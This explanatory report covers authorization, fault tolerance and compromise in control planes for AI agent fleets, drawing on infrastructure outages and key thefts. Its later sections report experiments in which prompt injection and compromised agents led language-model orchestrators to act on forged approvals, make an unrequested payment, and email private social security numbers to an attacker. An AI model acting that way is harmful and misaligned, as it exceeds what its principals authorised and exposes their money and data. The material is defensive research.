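A joint signature shows that enough parties approved, but generally not which ones. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) argues that authenticating each approver is a separate function from checking that there are enough of them, and that ordinary signatures can handle the authentication. An auditor who wants to know who released a patient's record would prefer separate signatures. However, *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) notes that a system that counts signatures is not interchangeable with one that accepts a single signature.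 A joint signature therefore seems better for a certificate authority's key, which much existing software has to recognise, and separate signatures for approvals that only the fleet's own enforcement points will read.

Code that counts signatures has to check that they come from different parties. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such code with three signers and 1,000 requests per scenario. The code refused every request with too few signatures and caught attempts to count one signer's key twice. This is evidence that the code follows its rule, but the simulated attackers did not try to steal a key or exploit the surrounding software.

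The enforcement point, not the language model, should check the approval. In tests on Claude, *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) found that the required number of signers limited which false approvals an attacker could construct, but didn't determine what the model did with them. When the attacker controlled just enough signers, Claude chose the action based on false information in 40% of cases with one required signer, and in 33% under a rule that separated duties between two. Under a two-of-three rule, it used true information only 0.8% of the time, so leaving the check to a model might also prevent a great deal of legitimate work.

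### What two of three buys

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising each authority in a given year, and each authority is unreachable 1% of the time. Under a two-of-three rule, the chance that at least two authorities fail is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, where *p* is the chance that one fails.

| Approvals required | Chance in a year that an attacker can forge approvals | Time without approvals |
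|---|---|---|
| A single authority | 2% | 1% (88 hours a year) |
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 0.0001% (32 seconds a year) |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.03% (2.6 hours a year) |
| All three | 0.0008% | 3.0% (260 hours a year) |

Only the two-of-three rule reduces both forgery risk and downtime compared with a single authority, to about one seventeenth and one thirty-fourth respectively.

These figures assume that the authorities fail independently. A shared cause with a 0.5% chance per year of compromising all three would raise the two-of-three risk from 0.12% to about 0.6%.

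An attacker can also collect shares over time if nobody notices the thefts. After five years, the chance that they have a given party's share is 9.6%, and the chance that they have at least two is 2.6%, which is more than 20 times the first-year risk. The parties can reduce this risk by refreshing their shares. They jointly choose a new random number *b*, and party *i* adds *b* × *i* to its share. In the toy example, *b* = 4 changes the shares from 8, 0 and 3 to 1, 8 and 4. The key is still 5, since 2 × 1 − 8 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. But a thief who combines the hospital's old share with the insurer's new one gets 2 × 8 − 8 = 8 instead of 5. Refreshing works only if the parties delete their old shares and the thief loses access to the first machine before breaking into the second.

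A two-of-three rule gives little protection against a bad policy if all three authorities apply the same rules automatically. It helps more if a person at each organisation reviews policy changes before signing them. These changes are rare enough for people to review, whereas nobody could review every tool call made by 300 agents.

### When the authorities have to agree on what has happened

Joint signing is enough when each authority can judge a request by itself. To certify billing agent 17, for example, each authority needs only the agent's public key, its attestation result and the rules. Other decisions depend on earlier events, such as whether someone has revoked an agent or already used an approval.

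Suppose the rules allow one refund per invoice, two of the three authorities have to sign, and an attacker controls the insurer's authority. A hijacked agent asks the hospital and the insurer to approve a refund, and both sign. It then asks the insurer and the billing company to approve the same refund. The insurer signs again, and the billing company signs because it has no record of the first approval, so the refund goes out twice. Requiring two signatures was supposed to protect against one compromised authority, but it fails here even though both honest authorities followed the rules.

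To prevent this, the authorities have to keep copies of the same record and agree on each new entry before they act. The insurer's authority gave different answers to different parties, which is an example of a Byzantine fault, where a component behaves arbitrarily. Replication that tolerates such faults needs at least four authorities.

Let *n* be the number of authorities and *f* the number that may be faulty. The group can't wait for more than *n* − *f* votes, because the faulty members may never reply. Any two sets of *n* − *f* voters have at least

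2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f*

members in common. At least one of these has to be honest, or the two sets could approve conflicting entries. The overlap must therefore be at least *f* + 1, so *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, which gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Tolerating one faulty authority requires four authorities, with three votes for each decision. Any two groups of three then share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest and will refuse the second refund. The hospital, the insurer and the billing company would therefore need a fourth partner to protect rules that depend on history. If authorities could only crash and never lie, 2*f* + 1 would be enough to tolerate *f* faulty ones, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier research. At the same failure rates as before, an attacker has a 0.23% chance per year of compromising at least two of the four authorities,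 and at least two are unreachable 0.06% of the time. Both figures are about twice those for at least two of three.

Trusted hardware can reduce the number. If each authority's hardware prevents it from signing two conflicting votes, a compromised authority can no longer tell the hospital one thing and the billing company another. *Breaking Fault Lines* (2026) lets a majority of the hardware-protected members pass a decision, provided that majority has at least *f* + 1 members. If too few of them are available, the group returns to the usual *n* − *f* votes from any members. *Right to History* (2026) describes an earlier design in which a protected append-only memory raised the tolerable share of faulty members from one third to one half but reduced performance by about 4%.

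All this applies to the control plane, not the agents. Replicas have to compute the same answer from the same input, or a correctly working replica that gives a different answer could be mistaken for a malicious one. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), classical Byzantine replication doesn't fit agents based on language models, because their outputs vary and their reasoning is opaque. *The Six Sigma Agent* takes majority votes among model outputs, but it assumes that wrong answers are accidental. That assumption fails if every copy reads the same document containing a prompt injection. A policy engine that applies fixed rules to recorded facts is much easier to replicate.

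### Finding authorities that are really separate

If one administrator's password controls all three of a company's signers, an attacker who steals it controls all three, even if they run on different clouds. Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* that a single organisation is by definition a single party, so it needs outside partners to divide its authority properly.

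Coordinating partners takes a lot of work. Dauterman and colleagues describe a system for Firefox's usage statistics in which Firefox runs one server and the non-profit Internet Security Research Group runs the other. When the non-profit set out to offer the same service to others, it had to debug and test software across organisations that had no common release process. Meta initially needed months to add each new advertiser to a system that split a calculation between Meta and the advertiser. The hospital, the insurer and the billing company are already separate organisations, but they would face similar work with every update.

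Dauterman and colleagues propose an auditable arrangement for developers without partners. The developer publishes the code and runs it on several servers with different kinds of trusted hardware. Each server attests to the hash of the code it is running and keeps a log of earlier hashes, so users can detect when a server runs something other than the published code. But a developer who can install updates can also publish a well-hidden backdoor, and giving up updates would leave security flaws unfixed.

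Someone also has to decide who joins and leaves the group. If one administrator can replace its members, that administrator can fill it with compromised machines. *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives this decision to the group itself. Members use Byzantine replication to agree on each change, based on attestation reports and the manufacturers' lists of vulnerable hardware, and refresh their secret shares when the membership changes. Xu and colleagues built a prototype on three kinds of trusted hardware and tested groups of up to 61 servers, enough to tolerate 20 faulty ones. They also point to a simpler design already used by the messaging service Signal, which divides users' recovery secrets among several kinds of trusted hardware and several cloud providers.

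### Logs that expose misuse

An organisation that can't divide its authority can still make misuse visible by keeping a transparency log. This is a public or shared record that its operator can add to, but nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed. The log that Nguyen and Husain designed uses hashes to chain each entry to the one before it. Transparency logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree instead, so that checking a single entry takes little computation.

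In a log of eight approvals, the operator hashes each approval, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. The operator signs this last hash, called the root. To prove that the third approval is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of the fourth, the combined hash of the first two and the combined hash of the last four. Anyone can recompute the root from these three hashes and the approval. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log contains all of an older one. *Right to History* cites a log of 80 million events whose proofs take 3 kilobytes.

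Enforcement points could refuse any approval without proof that it is in the log. Someone who stole the contractor's signing key would then have to record every false approval where the hospital could find it. Web browsers rely on similar logs to expose certificate authorities that issue false certificates.

A dishonest operator can still keep two versions of the log, one for the hospital and one for the enforcement points, each with valid proofs. The parties can detect this by comparing the roots they have received, or by having independent witnesses sign each root. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a tool that records AI policy decisions without either safeguard, and describes it as a source of local evidence that falls short of transparency. Outside witnesses matter because the party under suspicion may be keeping the log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global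 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations.

The log is more useful if it records the inputs to each decision. The design in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) applies fixed rules to signed facts, so an outsider can rerun the rules on the recorded facts and check that the authority decided correctly. This would expose an authority that had ignored its own policy.

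A log helps only after the fact, and only if somebody reads it. If the hospital checks the log every hour, a thief may have an hour to collect records. Logging is therefore a reasonable safeguard for a false certificate, which the hospital can revoke, or for a payment that the bank holds until the next day. The hospital cannot undo the release of a patient's record, which is a good reason to require a second signature first.

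## What happens when the central authority is unreachable or faulty

A central authority can still go offline or apply a bad rule to everyone at once, even if it proves what software it runs or shares its signing key. Google, AWS and the security company CrowdStrike have each published a detailed account of such a failure. These are only analogies, because none involved a fleet of AI agents, but each company was controlling a very large number of machines from one place, as a control plane does.

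### Bad policy data at Google, June 2025

Requests to Google Cloud's programming interfaces pass through Service Control, which checks that the caller is authorised and within its usage quota. Google runs a separate copy in each region, with a regional database. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers added a new quota check on 29 May 2025 and rolled out the code one region at a time. They saw no problem because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived.

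On 12 June, an update introduced such a policy with some blank fields. Google copies policy data around the world within seconds because quotas are global, so every region received it almost at once. The new code could not handle a blank field, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region. The regional copies gave no protection because Google had staged the rollout of the code but not of the data that triggered the crashes.

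Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40. In the region us-central1, however, the restarting copies overloaded the database by all querying it at once, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's first summary, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), gives three hours for the whole incident. The status entry stayed open for 7 hours and 27 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), because some products recovered later than Service Control. Google's status page also went down, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

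BTW Media notes that the failure did not directly affect infrastructure that was already running. A fleet whose agents need central approval for each action would fare worse.

Google promised to roll out policy data gradually and to keep new code switched off until engineers enable it in stages. It also promised to let requests through when a check in Service Control fails.

### Conflicting workers at AWS, October 2025

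AWS's outage began in the system that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program writes plans listing which servers should receive traffic, and three independent workers in separate groups of data centres apply them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of the workers came into conflict.

1. One worker checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusual delays.
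2. A second worker applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first worker, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second worker deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and so removed every address for the database in the Northern Virginia region.

The software could not repair the empty record, so engineers fixed it by hand. New connections to DynamoDB failed for almost three hours, and the effects on other services lasted until 2:20 the next afternoon, about 14 and a half hours after the start. AWS ran three workers so that the system could survive the loss of one, but running more than one also made this conflict possible.

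Running virtual machines stayed healthy, but customers could not start new ones. The service that issues temporary credentials returned errors during two periods of 88 minutes each. Some customers outside Virginia could not sign in either. Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, had a defect that made it look up users' groups in Virginia from every region. A fleet could have a similar hidden dependency, for example if every regional decision point fetched its list of roles from one server.

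AWS disabled the address automation worldwide until it could fix the conflict. It also said it would limit how much capacity one type of load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and add tests of the recovery procedure its engineers had to improvise.

### A faulty update at CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's sensor is security software that runs partly inside the Windows kernel. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent sensors a new set of detection rules, which it withdrew 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports. Withdrawing the rules protected machines that had not yet received them but did not repair the others. About 99% of sensors were back online by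 29 July.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new rule that examined a 21st input when the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor had never needed to read it. The program that validated updates was also written for 21 inputs, and it approved the rule. The sensor then read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

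Customers could already delay new versions of the sensor, but not new detection rules. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when to install them. It also added the missing check to the sensor.

Agent fleet operators distribute policies, approved hashes and system prompts in much the same way, and a small data file can do as much damage as new code. Federation would not have protected members that all accepted the same vendor's updates automatically. Mac and Linux machines did not crash, so a fleet with mixed operating systems would have kept some hosts running.

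### Outages that reached AI agents in 2026

Failures in 2026 affected agent products, though the published accounts don't include how many agents stopped or what work was lost. On 27 February, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that serves all its Gemini models. The filter lost capacity, and customers received errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. According to Google Cloud (2026), the failure also affected Dialogflow CX, Agent Assist and Google's own support agent, which rely on those models. The failure of a shared check on the model can therefore stop agents as effectively as the failure of a shared identity service.

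On 31 August, a fault in an authentication configuration disrupted many Microsoft 365 services and could cause prompts to Microsoft's Copilot assistant to fail, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft 365 outage explained*. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down?* reports that some users still had trouble on the third day, although availability was by then above 99%. Microsoft said a misconfiguration might be keeping authentication components from reaching part of its infrastructure. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) inferred from error messages that the cause was a certificate nobody had renewed.

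Microsoft's next large outage, on 12 November, spread through failover, which is meant to prevent outages. Microsoft 365 has two independent network gateways of different designs, and services can switch between them when something fails. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams moved to the gateway that serves Exchange email, as Microsoft's Charles Lamanna explained in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service. Microsoft (2026) says peak North American traffic then exposed a latent software defect that made servers unresponsive under load. Their traffic moved to healthy servers, which failed in turn. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*.

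The same could happen in a federation whose members back one another up. If the insurer's decision point took over all the hospital's requests without a limit, it might fail too. Microsoft plans to shrink its failure zones and partition the gateway's capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled*.

A central provider can also partition its customers. According to outages.live's *Okta* (2026), when login pages at the identity company Okta failed on 9 November, the fault affected organisations in one "cell", a separate section of the service. Partitioning gives a central authority some of the protection of federation, but it would not protect against a bad update sent to every cell.

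### Failing open and failing closed

An enforcement point that gets no answer from the decision point can refuse the request (failing closed), permit it (failing open), or keep applying the last rules it received (sometimes called failing static).

Google's promise to fail open is reasonable for a quota check, since the worst result is usually a customer exceeding a limit for a while. A hospital that applied the same setting to its identity check would release records to strangers. Each kind of check and each kind of request therefore needs its own setting.

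| Request during an outage | Harm from failing open | Harm from failing closed | Reasonable setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency-ward agent reads a patient's allergies | An intruder may read the allergy list | A doctor may treat the patient without it | Open to the hospital's own certified agents, with a log for later review |
| A billing agent reads a record to settle an invoice | An intruder may collect records | The invoice waits | Closed |
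| A scheduling agent moves an appointment | Staff have to correct some bookings | Patients have to telephone | Static |
| An agent changes a diagnosis code | A false entry may affect treatment | A clinician makes the change by hand | Closed |

The hospital can open the allergy list without dropping every check, because the enforcement point can still verify certificates offline. Staff would still need a way to read allergies without any agent, because the agent's own model may be down.

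These settings take effect only when the enforcement point detects a failure. AWS designed its customer support site to bypass an account-data service if that service did not respond successfully. In October 2025 the service responded with invalid data, so the bypass never started and the site locked out legitimate customers. Similarly, an agent fleet that fails open during an outage will still stop if a mistaken policy refuses every request. Operators need a way to restore the previous policy by hand, even when the control plane is down.

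### What a cut-off host cannot know

Failing static seems attractive because most rules don't change during a short outage, but a host may miss the change that was meant to stop a hijacked agent. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch (2002) showed in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* that when several machines share data over a network that can lose messages, no design can guarantee both that every working machine answers each request and that every answer reflects the latest completed change. A fleet therefore can't remove this risk and also answer every request.

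The proof compares two situations that look identical to the hospital's enforcement point. Suppose its connection to the central service failed at 11:55. In the first situation, nobody has revoked billing agent 17. In the second, an administrator revoked it at noon, but the message never arrived. At 12:05 the agent asks for a record.

The enforcement point has received the same messages in both situations, so it must respond the same way in both. The correct response is to permit the request in the first situation and refuse it in the second, so either answer will be wrong in one of them. The enforcement point can avoid a wrong answer by waiting for the connection to return, but the request goes unanswered while it waits.

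The argument doesn't depend on who owns the machines, so it also applies to a federation. If one of three authorities is cut off, a quorum lets the other two keep approving requests, but the isolated one still cannot. Gilbert and Lynch also showed that machines with clocks can offer a weaker guarantee, in which they may return stale answers while the network loses messages but stop doing so within a fixed time after it recovers. Expiring credentials use clocks to limit how long the enforcement point accepts a credential without contacting the authority before refusing it.

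### How long a credential should last

Suppose enforcement points check credentials offline, and each credential lasts for a time *T*. When the issuing service goes down, an agent can continue for at most *T*. If agents renew only at expiry, some stop almost immediately. If they renew at a shorter interval *R*, each has at least *T* − *R* left when the outage begins. With one-hour credentials renewed every 30 minutes, no agent stops during the first half hour, and all have stopped after an hour.

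A revoked agent can use its credential for the same length of time. Let *D* be the time between an intruder's takeover of an agent and the order to revoke it, and let *P* be the time the order takes to reach the issuing service. The service may renew the agent's credential just before the order arrives, so the intruder can act for up to

*D* + *P* + *T*

The next table compares one hour with five minutes, taking *P* as two minutes. Its 88-minute outage is as long as each period of errors in AWS's credential service. The table assumes that every request fails during the outage, although some requests to AWS succeeded.

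| | *T* = 1 hour | *T* = 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Longest an agent can work during an outage | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Least time an agent is stopped in an 88-minute outage | 28 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Longest misuse if detection takes 1 minute | 63 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Longest misuse if detection takes 30 minutes | 92 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Longest misuse if detection takes 8 hours | 542 minutes | 487 minutes |

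The shorter lifetime reduces the longest possible period of misuse by 87% if detection takes one minute, but by only 10% if it takes eight hours. A hospital that reviews its logs once a day would therefore gain little from five-minute credentials, and every outage would stop its agents almost at once. It would need automatic detection before shortening credential lifetimes.

The hospital could also keep one-hour credentials and send each revocation directly to its enforcement points. If the message arrives in 10 seconds, the longest misuse falls to *D* plus 10 seconds. If a network failure blocks the message, the credential still expires within the hour. This seems better than relying on very short lifetimes, as long as the hospital monitors whether its enforcement points are receiving the messages.

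Short lifetimes can also make recovery harder. After an outage longer than *T*, every agent needs a new credential at the same time. If the recovering service can issue only one credential every two seconds, it needs ten minutes to serve all 300 agents. The queue clears if credentials last an hour, but never clears if they last five minutes, because the first agents need new ones before the service has reached the last agents.

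AWS had this problem in October 2025 with its leases, the time-limited agreements through which its control software manages physical servers. When DynamoDB recovered, the software tried to renew leases across the region, but the renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to restrict incoming work and restart parts of the system, and they finished restoring the leases three hours after the database had recovered. Recovery in Google's us-central1 region slowed for a related reason, and Google plans to make restarting programs wait for random, increasing intervals before retrying.

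During AWS's outage, credentials on some Redshift machines expired, and the automation tried to replace the machines. It could not start new ones, so some data warehouses stayed unavailable until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began. An orchestrator that restarts an agent on a new host when its credential expires could similarly turn a short identity outage into a long one. Pausing the agent and keeping its work would be safer.

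### How a federation fails

Federation removes the one service whose outage would stop all 300 agents. Several organisations then have to keep their keys, approved hashes and revocations in sync, and one can fall behind without anyone noticing.

Suppose the billing company withdraws one of its signing keys. The hospital checks for changes every five minutes, the insurer checks every hour, and a pharmacy that has joined the federation checks once a day. The withdrawn key may therefore work at the pharmacy for another 24 hours. The delay *P* for the federation is the delay of its slowest member. If a member's checks have been failing unnoticed, it continues to use its stored copy, and the delay may have no limit.

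Members could agree to stop using any stored bundle of keys after, say, four hours without a successful check. This limits the delay, but if the billing company's endpoint goes down for five hours, its partners will refuse all its agents for the last hour.

Forgotten renewals become more common as the number of members grows. Suppose each member has a 5% chance per year of letting the certificate on its bundle endpoint expire. In a federation of eight, the chance of at least one lapse in a year is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. As with breaches, lapses are more frequent than under a single authority, but each does less damage. A lapse at the billing company would cut off only that company's agents, and only once its partners needed fresh keys.

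With attestation, even a good update can cause a failure. If the billing company installs new agent software at 9:00 and the hospital doesn't approve the software's hash until noon, the hospital will refuse healthy billing agents for three hours. Partners can avoid this by accepting both the old and the new hash during the rollout, but a staged rollout of the kind CrowdStrike adopted makes that period longer. If the update fixes a security flaw, the hospital must either accept vulnerable hosts throughout the rollout or remove the old hash early and refuse hosts that have not yet updated.

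A request between organisations can also depend on more services than a request under one authority. Suppose the contractor runs a token issuer, a verifier and a decision point, each available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are working 0.999³ of the time, so at least one is down for about 26 hours a year. Under federation, the billing agent's request needs the billing company's token service as well as the hospital's three services. All four are working 0.999⁴ of the time, so at least one is down for about 35 hours a year, though an outage at the billing company does not affect the hospital's internal requests.

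Agents already depend on chains of services run by different companies. Business Today's *Claude AI is down* reported that on 13 November 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude had trouble logging in and its coding agent was partly unavailable. Claude's connector to Microsoft 365 was failing at the same time because of an outage at Microsoft. An agent that needed to read a user's Microsoft 365 mail through Claude could not work until both companies had recovered.

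These calculations assume that the services fail independently, which is doubtful if the members rent from the same cloud region. Backup equipment may also share a fault. In October 2026, a Google Cloud data centre in the UK lost power although it had two controllers for its emergency generators. Both ran the same logic and used the same sensors, which detected voltage on a disconnected supply line, so neither started the generators. Some customers in neighbouring data centres also had problems, partly because displaced work overloaded those data centres. Members of a federation should compare where they host their token services, verifiers and decision points before assuming that these will fail independently.

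## What happens when a central authority or a federation member is compromised

Operators usually notice an outage within minutes, but an intruder who holds a valid signing key can work for weeks without causing an error. The best-documented cases come from identity services, which did for people and websites what a control plane does for agents.

### A stolen signing key at Microsoft, 2023

In May and June 2023, a group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, read the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related individuals. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group had obtained one of Microsoft's private signing keys and used it to make its own login tokens.

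The key should no longer have worked by then, because Microsoft created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced keys of this type by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It also had no automatic alert for keys that were too old, so the 2016 key stayed in use.

The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, because Microsoft managed consumer and enterprise keys in separate systems. But at customers' request, Microsoft began publishing both sets of keys at one address, without adequately updating the software libraries that had to tell them apart. Its enterprise mail service therefore accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. SPIFFE bans merging key bundles to prevent this mistake. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key and this flaw together gave access to essentially any Exchange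 Online account in the world.

Short token lifetimes give no protection against the theft of a signing key. The earlier limit on misuse, *D* + *P* + *T*, holds only if a thief has one credential and cannot renew it after revocation. A thief with the signing key can replace each expired token until services stop accepting the key. A fleet therefore needs a schedule for replacing its signing keys as well as its agents' credentials, and enforcement points that refuse a key after its retirement date.

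The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June. The next day, it was also flagged by one of the department's alert rules, which analysed a log of access to mailboxes. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and did not recognise the forged tokens until 26 June. By then the group had been reading some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud providers include adequate logs by default, at no extra charge.

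An agent fleet could look for forged tokens more directly. For example, the hospital could record the serial number of every token that its enforcement points accept, and compare that list each hour with the contractor's list of tokens issued. A token on the hospital's list but not the contractor's would be a strong sign that someone else has the signing key. The comparison wouldn't help against an intruder who can make the contractor's own service issue tokens, because those tokens would appear on both lists.

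Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft. When the review ended in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key, or whether the group had taken others. This matters for recovery because replacing a stolen key doesn't stop a thief who can steal the replacement the same way.

### A missing check in Entra ID, 2025

Entra ID, the Microsoft directory that can also hold agents' identities, had a flaw in 2025 that an attacker could exploit without stealing a key. In *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema explains that Microsoft's internal services use special tokens to act on behalf of users. He could request such a token for his own test directory, and an old interface accepted it for other customers' directories because the interface did not properly check which directory the token came from.

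Mollema could have become an administrator of almost any organisation's directory. An administrator can create identities, take over existing ones and grant permissions, so an attacker could presumably have taken over any agents registered in the directory. Customers could not have prevented this with stricter access policies, because the tokens bypassed them. Each token lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it.

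Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide three days later. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the vulnerability, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. SecurityWeek quotes Microsoft's notice that customers did not need to do anything. Such a fast repair is an advantage of central control, since a federation with the same flaw in its software would have to wait for every member to install the update.

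Microsoft found no sign in its internal data that anyone had abused the flaw. Its customers couldn't fully check this themselves, because neither requesting a token nor reading a directory through the old interface left a record. Changes made through that interface usually did leave one.

Separate keys probably limited the flaw's reach. Microsoft runs separate clouds for some governments, with their own token-signing keys, and Mollema thinks a token from the public cloud probably wouldn't have worked there. He couldn't test this because he had no access to those clouds. In the public cloud, an attacker could have moved quickly between organisations through the guest accounts they give one another's staff. Mollema estimated that an attacker could have gathered within minutes the information needed to compromise most directories, though he tried the individual steps only in his own.

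### DigiNotar and the danger of unlimited vouching

Microsoft was a central authority for its customers. Web browsers in 2011 relied on something closer to a federation, in which any of many certificate authorities (CAs) could certify any website. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the European Union's cyber-security agency, ENISA, describes how an attacker used one of these CAs, the Dutch company DigiNotar, to create false certificates for hundreds of websites, including Google and Skype.

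Fox-IT, which investigated the breach, found that the attacker had controlled all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers and altered log files, as SecurityWeek reports. It counted 531 false certificates for 344 domain names, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. One of these let the attacker impersonate Google to any browser that trusted it, as Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* explains. Google could not have prevented this by protecting its own keys.

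Browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses checked the false Google certificate's validity with DigiNotar between 4 and 29 August, and more than 99% of the addresses were in Iran, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. This is the best indication of how many people the certificate affected, but it is not a count of victims, because several people can share an address and one person can use several. It also covers only one of the 531 certificates.

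Parts of the logs were missing, so DigiNotar did not know about every certificate it had issued. Browser makers withdrew trust from all DigiNotar certificates, including the genuine ones used by Dutch government websites, because revoking only the known false certificates would have left any unknown ones valid. DigiNotar went bankrupt. The company had also failed to report the attack promptly to its customers or the authorities, which gave the attacker more time.

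A federation of agents faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If an intruder takes over the billing company's CA and deletes its logs, the hospital has to reject all 100 billing agents because it can't tell which certificates are false. The billing company could prepare for this by keeping a second CA key offline and giving its partners its public half in advance. Partners could then stop trusting the first key, and the genuine agents could return as soon as they had new certificates. A transparency log kept by someone else would make the false certificates easier to list.

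### Experiments with compromised debaters

Researchers have also studied compromise in systems where the orchestrator is a language model that plans the work, not a control plane.

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 356 tasks in 3,958 attack cases. In the tested system, five agents each propose an answer, read one another's reasoning and revise their own. An orchestrator then decides, and only it may change files, send payments or take similar actions. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The next table gives the results for 100 factual questions. The first column of figures covers only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack.

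| What the attacker controls | Correct answers that became wrong | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 14.8% | 58% |
| Two agents that promote the same wrong answer | 17.0% | 60% |
| Three agents that promote the same wrong answer | 28.3% | 49% |
| Three agents that each choose a wrong answer | 11.3% | 52% |
| Three agents that tell different agents different things | 5.7% | 74% |
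| The orchestrator | 100% | 100% |

The 100% figure for the orchestrator follows from the experiment's design, because Liu and colleagues instructed the compromised orchestrator to ignore the agents and return a chosen wrong answer, or to take a forbidden action itself. They present the result as a baseline for what direct control achieves. It supports the argument against giving a planning model the final say over actions, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could gain control of the orchestrator.

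When three of the five agents colluded, the orchestrator changed its answer in only 28.3% of cases, whereas a simple majority vote would always have followed them if they agreed. The orchestrator read the evidence and sometimes chose the minority's answer. At most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer abandoned it.

The same judgement also failed with one attacker among five agents. A vote would always give the honest answer if the four honest agents agreed, but 14.8% of correct answers became wrong when one attacker was present. The attacker may not have caused all of these changes, because honest agents sometimes disagree and answers can vary between runs. Even so, a language model that weighs arguments offers no guarantee, unlike a quorum, which offers one up to a known number of compromised parties.

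The samples are small. The percentages imply that GPT-4o answered about 53 of the 100 questions correctly without an attack, so 28.3% is 15 questions and 5.7% is three. Newer models did better against three colluding agents. The share of correct answers that became wrong fell to 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% (about two questions) with GPT-6 Astra. Unauthorised actions fell to 12% of runs with GPT-5 and 7% with GPT-6 Astra.

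Debate was less useful against unauthorised actions than against wrong answers. When attackers planted false documents in the agents' reference material, they succeeded 74% as often against the group as against a single agent. But in tasks that involved email, files or bank accounts, hidden instructions had a larger effect on the group than on a single agent in 11 of 12 comparisons.

In one example, the user asked only for a change of address. A hidden instruction made the agents read an unrelated bill, which contained an ordinary request for payment. An agent working alone read the bill but changed only the address. In a group of five, two agents at first recommended paying, all five did after the debate, and the orchestrator sent 98.70 from the user's account. The agents had persuaded one another to make a payment that the attacker's instruction did not mention.

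Some of the unauthorised actions were much less serious. In one case Liu and colleagues examined, the orchestrator saved its answer to a file although nobody had asked for one. The rates in the table therefore combine unnecessary files with actions that could do real damage.

### Leaks through a user's own permissions

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could obtain private data despite access control. An orchestrator directed one agent that searched an employee database and another that sent email. Only privileged users could access the table of social security numbers. The attacker was not privileged but could place text in the public part of the database. When a privileged user asked an ordinary question, that text could lead the agents to email the private numbers to the attacker.

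Four of the five models leaked data in at least one of 3,000 runs. GPT-4.1 mini did so about once every 4 to 9 questions, depending on the setting, and o4-mini did so only once in all its runs. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in this set-up, but it sometimes failed in a variant where the attacker tried to make the agents copy the data into the public table. All five models date from 2025, so the rates for current models could be quite different.

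Even a low rate matters if many people use the system. Naik and colleagues calculate that a rate of one in 500 could expose a company with 100 employees within five days. If each employee asks one question a day that reaches the attacker's text, the chance of at least one leak in five days is 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. Assuming one such question per employee per day is pessimistic, since most questions would probably not touch the affected record.

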